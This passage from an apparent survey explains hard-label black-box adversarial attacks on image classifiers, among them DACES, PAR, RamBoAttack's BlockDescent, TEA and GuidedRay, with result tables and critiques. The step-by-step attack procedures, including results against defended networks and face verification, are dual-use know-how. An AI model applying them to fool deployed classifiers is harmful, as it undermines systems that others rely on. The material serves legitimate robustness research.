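| 5,000 | 18.39 | 22.84 | 22.20 | 18.57 |
| 10,000 | 8.60 | 10.21 | 11.27 | 9.30 |
| 20,000 | 6.45 | 4.19 | 7.40 | 4.64 |

On ResNet-50, AHA was ahead for the first 10,000 queries but then improved by only 5% over the last 5,000. The low resolution is a likely reason, since Brunner's attacks with very smooth noise also got stuck. Li and colleagues suspect that the restriction speeds up the early stage but worsens the final result. On the vision transformer, AHA was never ahead.

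### A population of candidates

CAB, the evolutionary attack and AHA all test one candidate at a time. DACES, which Duwe introduced in 2026, tests a population of candidates in each round, or generation, as CMA-ES usually does. It also keeps only a diagonal covariance, but learns a mean as well as the variances. In its main version, each generation has 23 candidates, drawn as coarse patterns of 16 × 16 blocks. DACES ranks them by distance from the original, with non-adversarial candidates at the bottom. It then moves the mean toward the best candidates, giving the top six more than four fifths of the weight.

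The search starts at the original image, where small random changes don't alter the label. DACES therefore widens the distribution by about half in each generation until at least one candidate gets a wrong label. On ResNet-50, this never took more than three generations. The other three attacks start from an image that is already adversarial but usually much farther from the original.

Querying 23 candidates per generation would use up a budget quickly. DACES saves queries by testing only the candidates most likely to matter:

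- At first, it queries only the candidate closest to the original. If that one is adversarial, the more distant ones probably are too.
- Once a closest candidate has failed, it queries the six closest.
- When at least three quarters of those six fail, it queries the whole population.

DACES treats candidates it doesn't query as adversarial. If four of the six closest candidates turn out not to be adversarial, for example, four untested ones move into the top six and help set the new mean. Some of these may not be adversarial either, so the ranking is less reliable, but skipping their queries allows more generations.

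In an ablation with a population of 21, a budget of 30,000 queries would have allowed 1,428 generations if every candidate were queried. Selective querying averaged fewer than 12 queries per generation, which allowed 2,575 generations, or 80% more. Querying every candidate led to larger distortions at nearly all budgets. The ablation used only one random seed, but the result suggests that the benefit of extra generations outweighs the harm from occasional wrong assumptions.

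Duwe compared the attacks on seven ImageNet networks, three of them trained to resist adversarial examples. The table gives the median distortion from untargeted attacks on 200 images, averaged over the networks.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 30,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 20.08 | 2.38 | 1.58 |
| Dong and colleagues' evolutionary attack | 41.98 | 3.84 | 1.76 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 21.95 | 4.35 | 2.67 |
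| Triangle Attack | 8.91 | 6.12 | 5.46 |

DACES had half the distortion of the older evolutionary attack after 1,000 queries, but only 10% lower distortion after 30,000. Part of the early lead must come from starting at the original image, so the comparison doesn't show how much the population contributes. The lead also depends on the network. On VGG-16, the older attack ended at a distortion of 1.07 and DACES at 1.45, while CGBA-H reached 0.70. On the small images of CIFAR-100, the older attack was well ahead on both ResNets after 10,000 queries.

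Duwe tested only untargeted attacks, and the initial search relies on accepting any wrong label. Adding increasingly large random noise to a photograph soon produces a wrong label, but it would rarely produce a chosen label out of 1,000. A targeted version would probably have to start from an image of the target class, as the other attacks do, and would lose the advantage of starting close to the original.

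## Removing distortion patch by patch

Patch-wise Adversarial Removal (PAR), which Shi and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2022, copies a square patch of the original image back into the adversarial image. It then queries the model for its label and keeps the change if the image is still adversarial. The attacks in the previous section learn where to make their random steps larger, whereas PAR takes no random steps once it has a starting image. Shi and colleagues designed PAR for vision transformers and also use it to prepare images for other attacks.

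### Noise sensitivity

PAR rests on the idea that some patches of an adversarial image need their distortion and others don't. Let x be the original image and z the list of current differences from it. For a patch p and a number κ between 0 and 1, let z(p, κ) be the same list with the differences inside p multiplied by κ. The noise sensitivity of the patch is then

Sens(p) = the smallest κ for which x + z(p, κ) is still adversarial.

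The attack can remove all the distortion in a patch with a sensitivity of 0, at most 40% at 0.6, and none at 1.

Suppose an image has four patches and the decision boundary is flat. Each patch then adds points toward the wrong label in proportion to the distortion it keeps, and the image is adversarial as long as its total is at least 12 points.

| Patch | Distortion | Points | Noise sensitivity |
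|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 0.625 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |

The total distortion is √(6² + 5² + 4² + 2²) = 9, and the image has 15 points, three more than it needs. Patch B can lose three of its eight points, so five eighths of its distortion must stay. A and C can be removed entirely. These sensitivities hold only while the other patches are unchanged. Removing both A and C uses up the three spare points, which raises the sensitivity of D from 0.25 to 1.

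Shi and colleagues mapped the sensitivities of a small vision transformer by running a binary search on each of the 196 patches of a 224 × 224 image. With seven halvings per patch, such a map takes 1,372 queries, more than the 1,000 they allowed for a whole attack, so PAR needs a method that uses fewer queries.

### Why uniform shrinking stalls

A straight move toward the original multiplies the distortion of every patch by the same factor. In the example, this factor can't fall below 12/15, or 0.8, which leaves a total distortion of 7.2. A and C keep 80% of their distortion, although the attack could have removed the distortion from both at the start. More than half of the lost points come from B, so B is the main reason the shrinking has to stop.

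According to Shi and colleagues, the Boundary Attack has the same weakness. A step that reduces removable distortion in one patch often fails because it also changes a sensitive patch elsewhere, so the removable distortion remains at the end. The random part of a step can shift distortion between patches, but only slowly.

They suggest that this partly explains why the Boundary Attack slows down over time. It can't be the whole explanation, because under the flat-boundary model, the attack slows down severely even if every region is equally sensitive.

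### The algorithm

PAR keeps two masks with one entry per patch. The magnitude mask holds the L2 distortion of each patch. The sensitivity mask holds a 1 for each patch that PAR may still try to remove and a 0 for each patch where removal has failed. For an untargeted attack, PAR works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the original, doubling its standard deviation until the label is wrong.
2. Divide the image into large patches. For 224 × 224 images, Shi and colleagues start with 16 patches of 56 × 56 pixels.
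3. Multiply the two masks entry by entry and pick the patch with the highest product.
4. Replace this patch with the original pixels and query the classifier.
5. If the image is still adversarial, keep the change and set the patch's magnitude to 0. Otherwise, restore the distortion and set its entry in the sensitivity mask to 0.
6. When every product is 0, halve the side of the patches, reset the sensitivity mask to 1 and recompute the magnitudes.
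7. Stop after the smallest patch size (7 pixels in the main tests) or when the queries run out.

In the example, PAR tries the patches in the order A, B, C, D. Removing A leaves 13 points and succeeds. Removing B would leave 5 and fails. Removing C leaves 12 and succeeds, and removing D would leave 8 and fails. After four queries, only B and D remain distorted, and the total distortion is √29, or about 5.39.

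PAR then splits B and D into quarters. Suppose the distortion is even within each patch, but all eight of B's points come from one quarter and D's points are spread evenly. PAR can remove three quarters of B and nothing from D. After 12 queries in total, the distortion is 3.20, compared with 7.2 for uniform shrinking.

Every patch that is still distorted takes exactly one query per round, because either answer sets its product to 0, so the order of the patches doesn't change the number of queries in a complete round. The order matters because early removals use up the spare points, so the attack should first remove patches that have a lot of distortion for each point they supply. PAR can measure only the distortion. With random starting noise, the distortions of two 56 × 56 patches typically differ by only about 1%, apart from the effect of clipping, so the first round tries the patches in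 nearly random order.

### Results from 2022

The main tests used images that every tested model classified correctly. The table gives median distortions after 1,000 queries for ResNet-101 (a convolutional network) and vit_s16 (a small vision transformer). The 1,000 queries include those used by PAR.

| Attack | ResNet-101, alone | ResNet-101, after PAR | vit_s16, alone | vit_s16, after PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
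| Boundary Attack | 16.25 | 7.29 | 21.52 | 11.09 |
| Biased Boundary Attack, no surrogate | 9.00 | 4.89 | 13.86 | 8.83 |
| CAB | 11.20 | 4.73 | 18.69 | 6.19 |
| SurFree | 12.27 | 6.08 | 15.88 | 9.79 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 35.13 | 8.92 | 65.81 | 14.55 |

PAR alone reduced the median distortion from 58.60 to 9.19 on ResNet-101 and from 96.25 to 15.10 on vit_s16, a drop of 84% in both cases. Some of this reduction was easy, because the starting noise doubles until the label changes and so can be up to about twice as strong as necessary. A plain binary search would remove the excess, but the excess is at most about half of the starting distortion. HopSkipJumpAttack added almost nothing to PAR's result, so nearly all of its large improvement in the table is due to PAR.

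The means improved less on the transformer. PAR lowered the Boundary Attack's median distortion on vit_s16 by 48% but its mean by only 24%, from 36.53 to 27.81, so many images must have kept a large distortion.

In another test, on a small hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer, Shi and colleagues measured how much distortion each query removed. PAR averaged 0.673 over its 60 queries and the Boundary Attack 0.040 over 950. They removed similar totals, about 40 and 38. The ratio of 17 to 1 somewhat favors PAR, because any attack removes distortion more easily at the start, and the test doesn't report the Boundary Attack's first 60 queries separately.

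PAR helped SurFree very little on some models. On Inception-v3 with Tiny-ImageNet, SurFree's median distortion was 0.627 alone and 0.629 after PAR. On one hybrid model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of photographs, the median rose from 0.949 to 1.008. The means still fell in both cases, from 1.233 to 1.171 and from 2.250 to 1.912. PAR seems to help mainly on images where SurFree would otherwise get stuck. The results for another ImageNet-21k model are hard to trust, because six different attacks all have a median of 2.218 after PAR.

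### Why PAR starts with large patches

Shi and colleagues varied the largest and smallest patch sizes and used the rest of the 1,000 queries for the Boundary Attack. The table gives the average number of queries PAR used and the median distortion at the end.

| Patch sizes in pixels | VGG-19, PAR queries | VGG-19, distortion | vit_s16, PAR queries | vit_s16, distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 to 56 | 17 | 6.21 | 17 | 10.35 |
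| 112 to 7 | 196 | 4.31 | 249 | 8.76 |
| 56 to 7 | 203 | 4.34 | 247 | 8.62 |
| 14 to 7 | 415 | 4.79 | 449 | 9.17 |
| 56 to 1 | 812 | 4.95 | 831 | 8.97 |
| 7 to 1 | 945 | 13.05 | 970 | 24.93 |

Starting at 14 pixels instead of 112 more than doubled the queries on VGG-19, because the first round has 256 patches. In the last row, the first round has 1,024 patches, more than the whole query budget. A successful query on a large patch makes four queries on its quarters unnecessary, so trying the larger size first saves queries if more than a quarter of the attempts succeed. Very small patches are also wasteful, because a successful query may clean only a single pixel.

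The differences between the better settings are too small to rank them. The combination of 56 and 7 pixels gave 4.34 on VGG-19 and 8.62 on vit_s16 here, but 4.82 and 11.09 in the main test.

The query counts also reveal how much of the image was still distorted after each round. On VGG-19, lowering the smallest size from 56 to 28 pixels added 27.7 queries. Each remaining patch of 56 pixels splits into four, so about 6.9 of the 16 patches, or 43% of the image, were still distorted. The same calculation gives 21% after the 28-pixel round and 10% after the 14-pixel round. On vit_s16 the shares are 51%, 29% and 12%. (The counts also imply that PAR searches the smallest size, although the printed algorithm would stop just before it.)

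Other black-box attacks also go from coarse to fine. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) searches over large blocks first, then splits each into four and continues from the coarse result. RayS flips the direction of change in whole blocks and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. Liu and colleagues criticise RayS for dividing the image into equal blocks regardless of its content, which can break up coherent regions and combine parts whose effects cancel. PAR's fixed grid has a related weakness, because a small sensitive object where four patches meet can block the removal of all four until a later round.

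### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Shi and colleagues give two reasons why transformers should be harder to attack with uniform steps. Transformers are less sensitive to noise overall, so the attack has to start from a larger distortion. Their sensitivity also varies more between patches, since each patch enters the network separately.

The first point holds for some models. The median starting distortion was between 35 and 59 on the four convolutional networks in the main ImageNet test and about 95 on the two transformer-based models. But two other models with transformer layers, tested in the appendix, started at only 42 and 49. Differences in model size or training could also explain the gap. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, notes that early claims of robustness often compared large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. Shi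 and colleagues don't report matching their models for size or training.

The evidence for the second point is mainly heat maps for a few images. On ResNet-101, only a few patches affected the label, while patch sensitivity varied widely on a hybrid transformer. PAR doesn't help more on transformers, as it should if this difference were decisive. It reduced the Boundary Attack's median by 46 to 55% on the four convolutional networks and by 36 to 59% on nine transformers and hybrids. PAR can work even when only a few patches are sensitive and many are harmless, as on ResNet-101.

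Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) made a better-controlled comparison in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* They trained pairs of similarly sized models in the same way and disturbed patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The table shows the share of images whose label changed.

| Disturbed patches, out of 196 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small, a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 32 with natural corruption, such as noise or blur | 3.7% | 1.8% |
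| 96 with natural corruption | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 1 optimised with gradients | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 optimised with gradients | 59.3% | 95.4% |

The transformer is less affected by ordinary corruption but much easier to fool with a carefully designed patch. Gu and colleagues attribute both to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs its patches against one another. Attention gives little weight to a corrupted patch, but an attacker can design a patch that receives more. PAR's starting noise is random and so resembles ordinary corruption, which is consistent with the large starting distortions on some transformers. *Patch-Fool* (2022) likewise found that transformers aren't always more robust, and that the ranking depends on how many pixels in a patch the attacker changes and by how much.

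Gu and colleagues also found that optimised patches worked about equally well anywhere in the image on a small transformer, but best near the centre on ResNet-18. This is consistent with the uneven heat maps, because the sensitive patches are in different places in different images and average out. *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) describes a finer pattern in transformers that repeats from patch to patch, probably because the network applies the same weights to each patch.

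*Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Shi and Wang, 2024) later tested PAR with up to 4,000 queries on each of 100 images. PAR alone reduced median distortion to 4.5 on ResNet-50 and 1.5 on VGG-16, but only to 11–20 on three DeiT transformers and 20–29 on three Swin transformers. This may be due more to stronger starting noise than to less effective removal, since PAR removed the same share of the noise on ResNet-101 and vit_s16 in the 2022 tests.

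Zhou and colleagues object that PAR can only keep or erase a patch. In the four-patch example, it can't trim B to the 62.5% that B needs at the start. Their attack, AdvViT+, changes smooth patterns within each patch by adjustable amounts, and reached a median of 2.2 on the smallest DeiT model, compared with 10.6 for PAR. It worked best with 16-pixel patches, the size the transformer uses. The median was 2.5 at 16 pixels, 3.1 at 8 and 3.8 at 20, although 20 doesn't divide evenly into a width of 224. On the two convolutional networks, an older attack that AdvViT+ builds on did better.

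### Starting from a photograph

To support their argument about the Boundary Attack, Shi and colleagues prove that if a move fails, undoing the change in a more sensitive patch is more likely to make the image adversarial again than undoing it in a less sensitive one. The proof assumes that the starting noise has mean zero and the same variance at every pixel.

This holds for random starting noise but not for a photograph of the target class, which may match the original in one patch and differ completely in the next. A patch can then be sensitive in the paper's sense simply because it contains so much distortion, and the conclusion can be false. Suppose patch E has a distortion of 20 and gains one point per unit, while patch F has a distortion of 2 and gains five points per unit, so E supplies 20 points and F supplies 10. With five points to spare, E has a sensitivity of 0.75 and F has a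 sensitivity of 0.5. But a random change of equal size moves F's points five times as far, so F is more likely to cause a failure.

The proof is also loose for random noise. It treats a patch as the cause of a failure once the noise on a single pixel falls below the patch's sensitivity, but sensitivity is defined by reducing the noise on all 256 pixels of a 16 × 16 patch together.

PAR doesn't depend on the proof, because it tests every removal with a query. In a targeted attack, removing distortion means pasting pieces of the original image into the starting photograph until only the parts of the photograph that produce the target label remain. On one hybrid transformer, PAR reduced the median distortion from 152.3 to 39.8, compared with 52.6 for the Boundary Attack. That is a 24% advantage, half the 48% PAR achieved on the same model when starting from random noise. Shi and colleagues don't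 report targeted attacks in which another method continues from PAR's result.

### Large differences and sensitive regions

PAR and the regional mask of Brunner and colleagues both start where the current image differs most from the original. The mask helps if the classifier is especially sensitive there, whereas PAR's removals succeed if the classifier is insensitive there. PAR uses one query per patch to test this, while the mask is applied without a test. Brunner and colleagues also suggested masks based on the most salient features of the target class, which would come closer to measuring sensitivity, but left them for future work.

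After PAR has finished, a large difference does indicate a sensitive region, because PAR has removed nearly all the noise it could. The two methods should therefore work well together. On VGG-19, PAR reduced the median distortion to 18% of its starting value, so roughly 3% of the image was still distorted if the remaining noise was spread evenly. An ordinary Boundary Attack continuing from there would put about 97% of each random step's energy into patches that PAR has cleaned, while a masked step would leave those patches unchanged.

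The results for CAB, which draws its steps in proportion to the current distortion, fit this explanation. PAR lowered CAB's median by 58% on ResNet-101 and 67% on vit_s16, compared with 55% and 48% for the Boundary Attack. But CAB's shrinking steps also make it especially dependent on a close starting image, and that dependence could produce the same result.

*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses sensitivity to decide where to add distortion when attacking models that answer questions about images in text. The attack blanks out one patch of the original image at a time, measures how much the meaning of the answer changes, and puts optimised noise into the most sensitive patches first. This ranking leaves out interactions between patches, because testing every combination would take far too many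 queries. PAR tests each removal with all the earlier ones in place, so it accounts for some interactions without extra queries, but only those that arise in the order it follows.

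## The starting image and its effect on the result

PAR saves queries by giving a second attack a closer starting image. The starting image can also determine how close an attack gets to the original, however many queries it makes. On a flat boundary, small improvements lead to the same nearest point from any start, so a poor start only increases the number of queries. A curved boundary can have several local minima, where every small step that keeps the image adversarial moves it farther from the original. An attack that reaches one usually stays there, even if another part of the boundary is much closer.

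Targeted attacks are probably more at risk of ending in a bad local minimum. *CGBA* (2023), which introduced CGBA-H, plots the boundary for five untargeted and five targeted examples. The boundary is nearly flat in the untargeted examples but strongly curved in the targeted ones, where the region of the target class is also narrow. In 2019, Chen and colleagues warned that their targeted HopSkipJumpAttack might end in a bad local minimum because it starts from an arbitrary image of the target class.

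*BOSH* (2019) tested Sign-OPT, a label-only attack that gradually turns its search direction, from about 400 random starts on a network for handwritten digits. The final distortions ranged from 1.36 to 1.55. The starting point had less effect on a gradient-based attack. *BOSH* attributes this to label-only attacks moving only along the boundary, while gradient-based attacks can also pass through the regions on either side.

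### Pairs of images on which attacks get stuck

In *RamBoAttack*, Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021) examined how often attacks get stuck on CIFAR-10. They paired each of the 10,000 test images with a starting image from each of the nine other classes, giving 90,000 pairs, and allowed 50,000 queries per pair. They call a pair a hard case if the distortion stays above a threshold, usually 0.9. A distortion of 0.9 is only about four brightness steps per colour value, so it may still be hard to notice, but it is three times the 0.3 that Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack reportedly reach within 10,000 queries.

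The Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack all had hard cases, which were much more common for some pairs of classes than for others. Extra queries don't necessarily help. In one example, with a car as the original image and a dog as the starting image, the attacks that estimate a gradient made no further progress even with 100,000 queries.

A starting image that works well for one attack can work poorly for another. Vo and colleagues give an example with two dog photographs as starting images for attacks on the same car image. The Boundary Attack got closer to the car image from the first photograph, whereas Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack got closer from the second.

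Choosing the closest starting image doesn't solve the problem either. Vo and colleagues still encountered the hard cases when they followed the procedure of *Sign-OPT* (2019), which compares 100 training images of the target class and takes the best direction.

### A boundary with two dips

To show how an attack gets stuck, Vo and colleagues constructed a classifier for points in a plane. Its boundary is the curve

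z₂ = (z₁ − 2)(z₁ − 1)²(z₁ + 1)³,

with the target class above it and the original's class below. The curve has a dip to −2.05 at z₁ = 0.10 and a deeper one to −2.93 at z₁ = 1.74. Between them, it rises to a hump of height 0 at z₁ = 1. If the original lies below the dips, an attack at the bottom of the wrong one has to climb the hump to reach the other, which first takes it farther from the original.

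Vo and colleagues ran each attack 100,000 times from the same starting point. The Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT never found the point nearest to the original, and HopSkipJumpAttack found it in 2.5% of runs. From other starting points, all three could find it.

The example explains the mechanism but can't show how common it is. In a plane, the boundary is a curve, and an attack can only move left or right along it, whereas the boundary for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,071 dimensions, and some directions may lead around a hump that looks impassable in a two-dimensional slice.

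### How BlockDescent moves

Vo and colleagues' remedy, BlockDescent, changes small blocks of the image without estimating a gradient or following the boundary. Each attempt has four stages:

1. Choose one or more random positions in the image, each in one colour channel, and take the 3 × 3 block of colour values around each position.
2. Move every value in these blocks toward the original by the same amount δ, which here is an absolute change and not a fraction of the distortion.
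3. Calculate the distance to the original. If it hasn't fallen, discard the candidate without a query.
4. Otherwise, query the classifier and keep the candidate if it is adversarial.

A cycle ends when every position has had its turn, and δ then shrinks by a fixed factor. The settings depend on the size of the image:

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks moved at once | 1 | 16 |
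| First value of δ | the largest difference from the original | the median difference |
| Factor by which δ shrinks | 1.2 | 2 |
| Candidates per cycle | 3,072 | 9,408 |

The distance check is needed because a fixed step can overshoot. If a value differs from the original by a, moving it toward the original by δ changes its squared difference by δ² − 2aδ. Summed over the chosen blocks, this means the candidate is closer exactly when their average difference is greater than δ/2. On CIFAR-10, the first cycle therefore queries only blocks whose average difference is more than half the largest difference in the image. Blocks that nearly match the original are tried later, when δ is smaller, and skipped candidates use no queries.

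If the first δ is too small, progress is slow from the start, but if it is too large, nearly every candidate overshoots and the attack has to go through several cycles before δ is useful. In a test on 100 pairs of ImageNet images, the factor by which δ shrinks made little difference overall, although a factor of 2 worked best.

Large steps can also carry the attack out of a local minimum. In the two-dimensional example, a step of 1.5 to the right from the bottom of the shallow dip crosses a region of the other class and ends inside the deeper dip. BlockDescent tests only the end point, so that region doesn't stop it. If the original lies far enough to the right, the step also reduces the distance to it, and the attack accepts the step. A walk in small steps along the boundary would have to climb the hump.

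Unlike PAR, BlockDescent can remove part of the difference in one place and return there in the next cycle.

### When the attack changes methods

BlockDescent is slow on its own because each move changes only a few values. RamBoAttack therefore starts with gradient estimation, switches to BlockDescent when progress stalls, and then returns to gradient estimation. One version starts with HopSkipJumpAttack and the other with Sign-OPT. Both finish with Sign-OPT, which Vo and colleagues found better at small refinements.

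During the first phase, the attack compares the distortion at intervals of 400 or 500 queries on CIFAR-10, and 1,000 or 2,000 on ImageNet. It switches when the distortion has fallen by less than 0.01 or 1, respectively. BlockDescent's progress is more erratic, so its rule uses a moving average. With D_l for the distortion after query l, q for the current query and T for the length of the interval, the average is

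Δ = (1/T) Σ (D_l − D_{l+T}), summed from l = q − 2T to q − T.

The last phase begins when Δ is below 0.01 on CIFAR-10, with T = 500, or below 0.1 on ImageNet, with T = 1,000.

These rules detect slow progress, which is not always a sign of a local minimum. Under the flat-boundary model, a random walk also slows down near the best possible point, where switching methods doesn't help. However, switching by mistake does little damage because BlockDescent accepts only images that are closer to the original.

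### Fewer hard cases but similar medians

On the 90,000 pairs from CIFAR-10, RamBoAttack had about a tenth as many hard cases as Sign-OPT or HopSkipJumpAttack at distortion thresholds from 0.9 to 1.1. It had about a fifth as many at 0.8 and half as many at 0.7. Many of the difficult pairs therefore still ended with a distortion between 0.7 and 0.9, but far fewer ended above 0.9.

The difference is much smaller for a typical image. Vo and colleagues also tested sets in which every original class appears equally often, with 900 targeted pairs from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from ImageNet. The table gives the distortion after 50,000 queries.

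| Attack | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, mean | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.319 | 0.399 | 20.71 | 23.73 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.273 | 0.460 | 4.87 | 7.09 |
| Sign-OPT | 0.267 | 0.420 | 5.87 | 7.79 |
| RamBoAttack, starting with HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.260 | 0.300 | 3.92 | 4.80 |
| RamBoAttack, starting with Sign-OPT | 0.261 | 0.306 | 3.84 | 5.02 |

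On CIFAR-10, starting HopSkipJumpAttack with BlockDescent lowered the median distortion by 5% and the mean by 35%. The standard deviation fell from 0.683 to 0.178, as one would expect if a minority of runs get badly stuck and BlockDescent frees most of them. The Boundary Attack had a higher median than HopSkipJumpAttack but a lower mean, so its random steps may have kept it from getting as badly stuck.

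On ImageNet, the same version of RamBoAttack needed more queries to overtake HopSkipJumpAttack. After 25,000 queries, its mean distortion was 11.33, compared with 11.91 for HopSkipJumpAttack. Newer attacks reach a similar median distortion in fewer queries. In the tests reported in *CGBA*, CGBA-H had a median of 4.03 after 20,000 queries on ResNet-50. Vo and colleagues attacked the same network but used different image pairs. Medians give little information about hard cases, so it remains unclear whether CGBA-H has fewer of them.

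Vo and colleagues also compared the attacks on hard pairs alone, using 400 from CIFAR-10 for each set of rivals and 120 from ImageNet. RamBoAttack did better on every set. This comparison favours it, because the other attacks had already failed on these pairs, and any different attack would probably succeed on some of them. A better test used 115 CIFAR-10 pairs that were hard for RamBoAttack. Even on these, its mean and median distortions were lower than those of the other three attacks.

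To measure how much the starting image matters, Vo and colleagues took 100 hard pairs for each set of competing attacks and replaced each pair's starting image with ten random ones. RamBoAttack's distortion was lower on average and varied less. On ordinary pairs, all the attacks did about equally well, so the choice of starting image seems to affect the final distortion mainly in difficult cases.

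Dong and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that their evolutionary attack on face recognition can find a minimal change starting from any image of the target person. Their task may be easier in this respect, since face verification only requires deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

RamBoAttack's advantage on defended CIFAR-10 networks was clearest against a region-based classifier, which labels many random points around an image and returns the most common label. This disrupts attacks that follow the decision boundary, because the boundary becomes hard to locate precisely, but BlockDescent doesn't need to locate it. On networks with adversarial training or defensive distillation, RamBoAttack did about as well as Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack. Adversarial training reduced RamBoAttack's success rate at a distortion of 1.0 with 25,000 queries to about 43%, compared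 with 99% on an undefended network.

### Choosing or constructing a better start

BlockDescent is meant to correct for a bad start. An attacker with several images of the target class can also choose a better starting image. *CGBA* describes a test with up to 50 such images. The attack finds a boundary point between each image and the original, then starts from the point closest to the original. With one image, this point was at a distance of about 85 and took about 20 queries to find. With 50 images, the distance was more than 30 lower, and the search took about 110 more queries.

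That is a little over two queries per extra image, too few for a full binary search on each. Fewer queries are needed if the attack first tests one point on each new line, at the best distance so far, and runs a binary search only if that point has the target label. If the images come in random order, about 3.5 of the 49 extra images will improve on all earlier ones, on average. At 20 queries per search, the 49 tests and 3.5 searches would take 49 + 70 = 119 queries, close to the reported number.

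This is a large gain for so few queries. With a single random starting image, CGBA-H needed about 1,000 queries on ResNet-50 to reach a median of 56. But the attacker must have 50 suitable images, and starting close doesn't guarantee a good final result, as the hard cases show.

Diehl and colleagues instead build a starting image from the pasted patches mentioned earlier. A surrogate model finds the important parts of several target-class photographs, such as an animal's face. The method then pastes these parts into the original at random sizes and positions, ranks 50 candidates by distance, and queries them in that order until one gets the target label. This usually takes no more than ten queries. After they tuned the attack for such starts, it needed a median of 1,028 queries to succeed, down from 1,541 with the standard settings.

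Some of these starting images were already below the success threshold. Diehl and colleagues see this as a problem with the benchmark, because an image that visibly contains both a car and a dog shouldn't count as adversarial just because the classifier returns "dog".

For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues choose the first direction without any queries. They split the original image into blocks, measure how strong its coarse and fine patterns are, and draw a random pattern with a matching mix of frequencies. They report that the decision boundary is closer in this direction than in purely random ones. The method uses no information about any target class.

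### Keeping the edges of the starting image

Swaminathan and Akgün designed their Targeted Edge-informed Attack (TEA) for attackers with only a few hundred queries and a single image of the target class. They assume that the outlines in this image are especially important to its label, partly because the early layers of image classifiers respond to edges. TEA therefore first moves its smooth areas toward the original image and largely preserves the edges.

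A Sobel filter, which measures how quickly brightness changes from pixel to pixel, finds the edges in the starting image. Blurring them gives a mask M with values near 1 at edges and near 0 in smooth areas. With x for the original and c for the current image, the basic move is

c ← c + α(x − c) ⊙ (1 − M),

where α is the step length. TEA first applies this move to the whole image, lengthening the step by 10% after each success and stopping at the first failure. In one example, this phase took 15 queries and reduced the distance by about 20%.

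The second phase changes square patches of random size where the images still differ strongly. A bell-shaped weight makes the change fade out toward the border of each patch, since a sharp border would create a new edge. Like BlockDescent, TEA discards a candidate without a query if it isn't closer, but TEA requires an improvement of at least 0.1%. The phase ends after 25 failures in a row, which happens after an average of 554 to 602 total queries, depending on the network. CGBA-H then takes over.

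In Swaminathan and Akgün's tests on four ImageNet networks, TEA needed an average of 251 queries to reduce the original distance by 60%, compared with 845 for AHA, the next fastest attack. The table compares the median distortion of CGBA-H alone with that of TEA followed by CGBA-H.

| Queries | ResNet-50, CGBA-H | ResNet-50, TEA first | Vision transformer, CGBA-H | Vision transformer, TEA first |
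|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.82 | 41.11 | 49.39 | 38.48 |
| 2,500 | 39.70 | 29.75 | 32.57 | 28.13 |
| 5,000 | 22.84 | 18.34 | 18.57 | 18.51 |
| 10,000 | 10.21 | 8.80 | 9.30 | 9.42 |
| 20,000 | 4.19 | 4.01 | 4.64 | 4.96 |

TEA's lead on ResNet-50 shrank from 30% after 1,000 queries to 4% after 20,000. On the vision transformer, it had disappeared by 10,000. A better starting image therefore saved queries early on but barely changed the typical final result. This doesn't contradict Vo and colleagues' finding that the largest differences occurred in a minority of hard cases, because medians can't show whether TEA helps with those.

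The early results are also conspicuous. A distortion of 41 means a typical change of 27 brightness steps per colour value. TEA may not need the fewest queries to get a closer start when more target images are available. Its median distortion on ResNet-50 was 73 after 100 queries and 60 after 200, while the search through 50 images in *CGBA* got below 55 with about 130 queries. The two tests used different image pairs, so this comparison is only approximate.

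Swaminathan and Akgün don't report results for TEA without the edge mask, so some of its gain may come from moving patches separately rather than from the mask. Moving patches separately also works for PAR and BlockDescent. Their comparison with HopSkipJumpAttack is unreliable. Its median distortion on ResNet-50 after 20,000 queries was 79.6 in their tests but 7.99 in those reported in *CGBA*, which suggests a fault in the setup.

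### Searching for a direction that reaches the target class

The attacks above start from an image that already has the target label. GuidedRay (Yuan et al., 2026) has to find such an image first, because it limits the L∞ distance and searches only directions in which every colour value changes by the same amount, up or down. One such direction raises each value where a photograph of the target class is brighter than the original and lowers it where the photograph is darker. But this direction ignores how large the differences are, so following it may never reach the target class.

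Yuan and colleagues tested 200 distances along each of 5,000 directions per dataset, based on target-class photographs. The directions reached the target class 38.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, 11.9% on CIFAR-100 and 10.1% on ImageNet. With photographs from other classes, the rates were 21.5%, 3.6% and 0.5%. Using a target-class photograph therefore improves the odds, especially on ImageNet, but a single direction usually fails.

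Further attempts help only if they are different enough. On CIFAR-10, at least one direction worked in 73% of trials with 200 similar directions, compared with 98% of trials with 200 diverse ones. The average success rate of individual directions was about the same in both cases, at 38% and 40%. If the 200 attempts were independent, a 38% rate would make at least one success practically certain, so similar directions evidently tend to fail together.

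GuidedRay therefore produces varied candidates from the photograph and tests each with a single query:

1. Alter the photograph at random by adding noise, rotating it, cropping and enlarging it, or changing its colours.
2. Derive a direction from the altered photograph as above.
3. Change every colour value of the original in this direction by the root-mean-square difference between the original and the altered photograph. The result is as far from the original in L2 distance as the altered photograph is.
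4. Query this image. If it has the target label, use a binary search to find the boundary along the direction. Otherwise, try another candidate.

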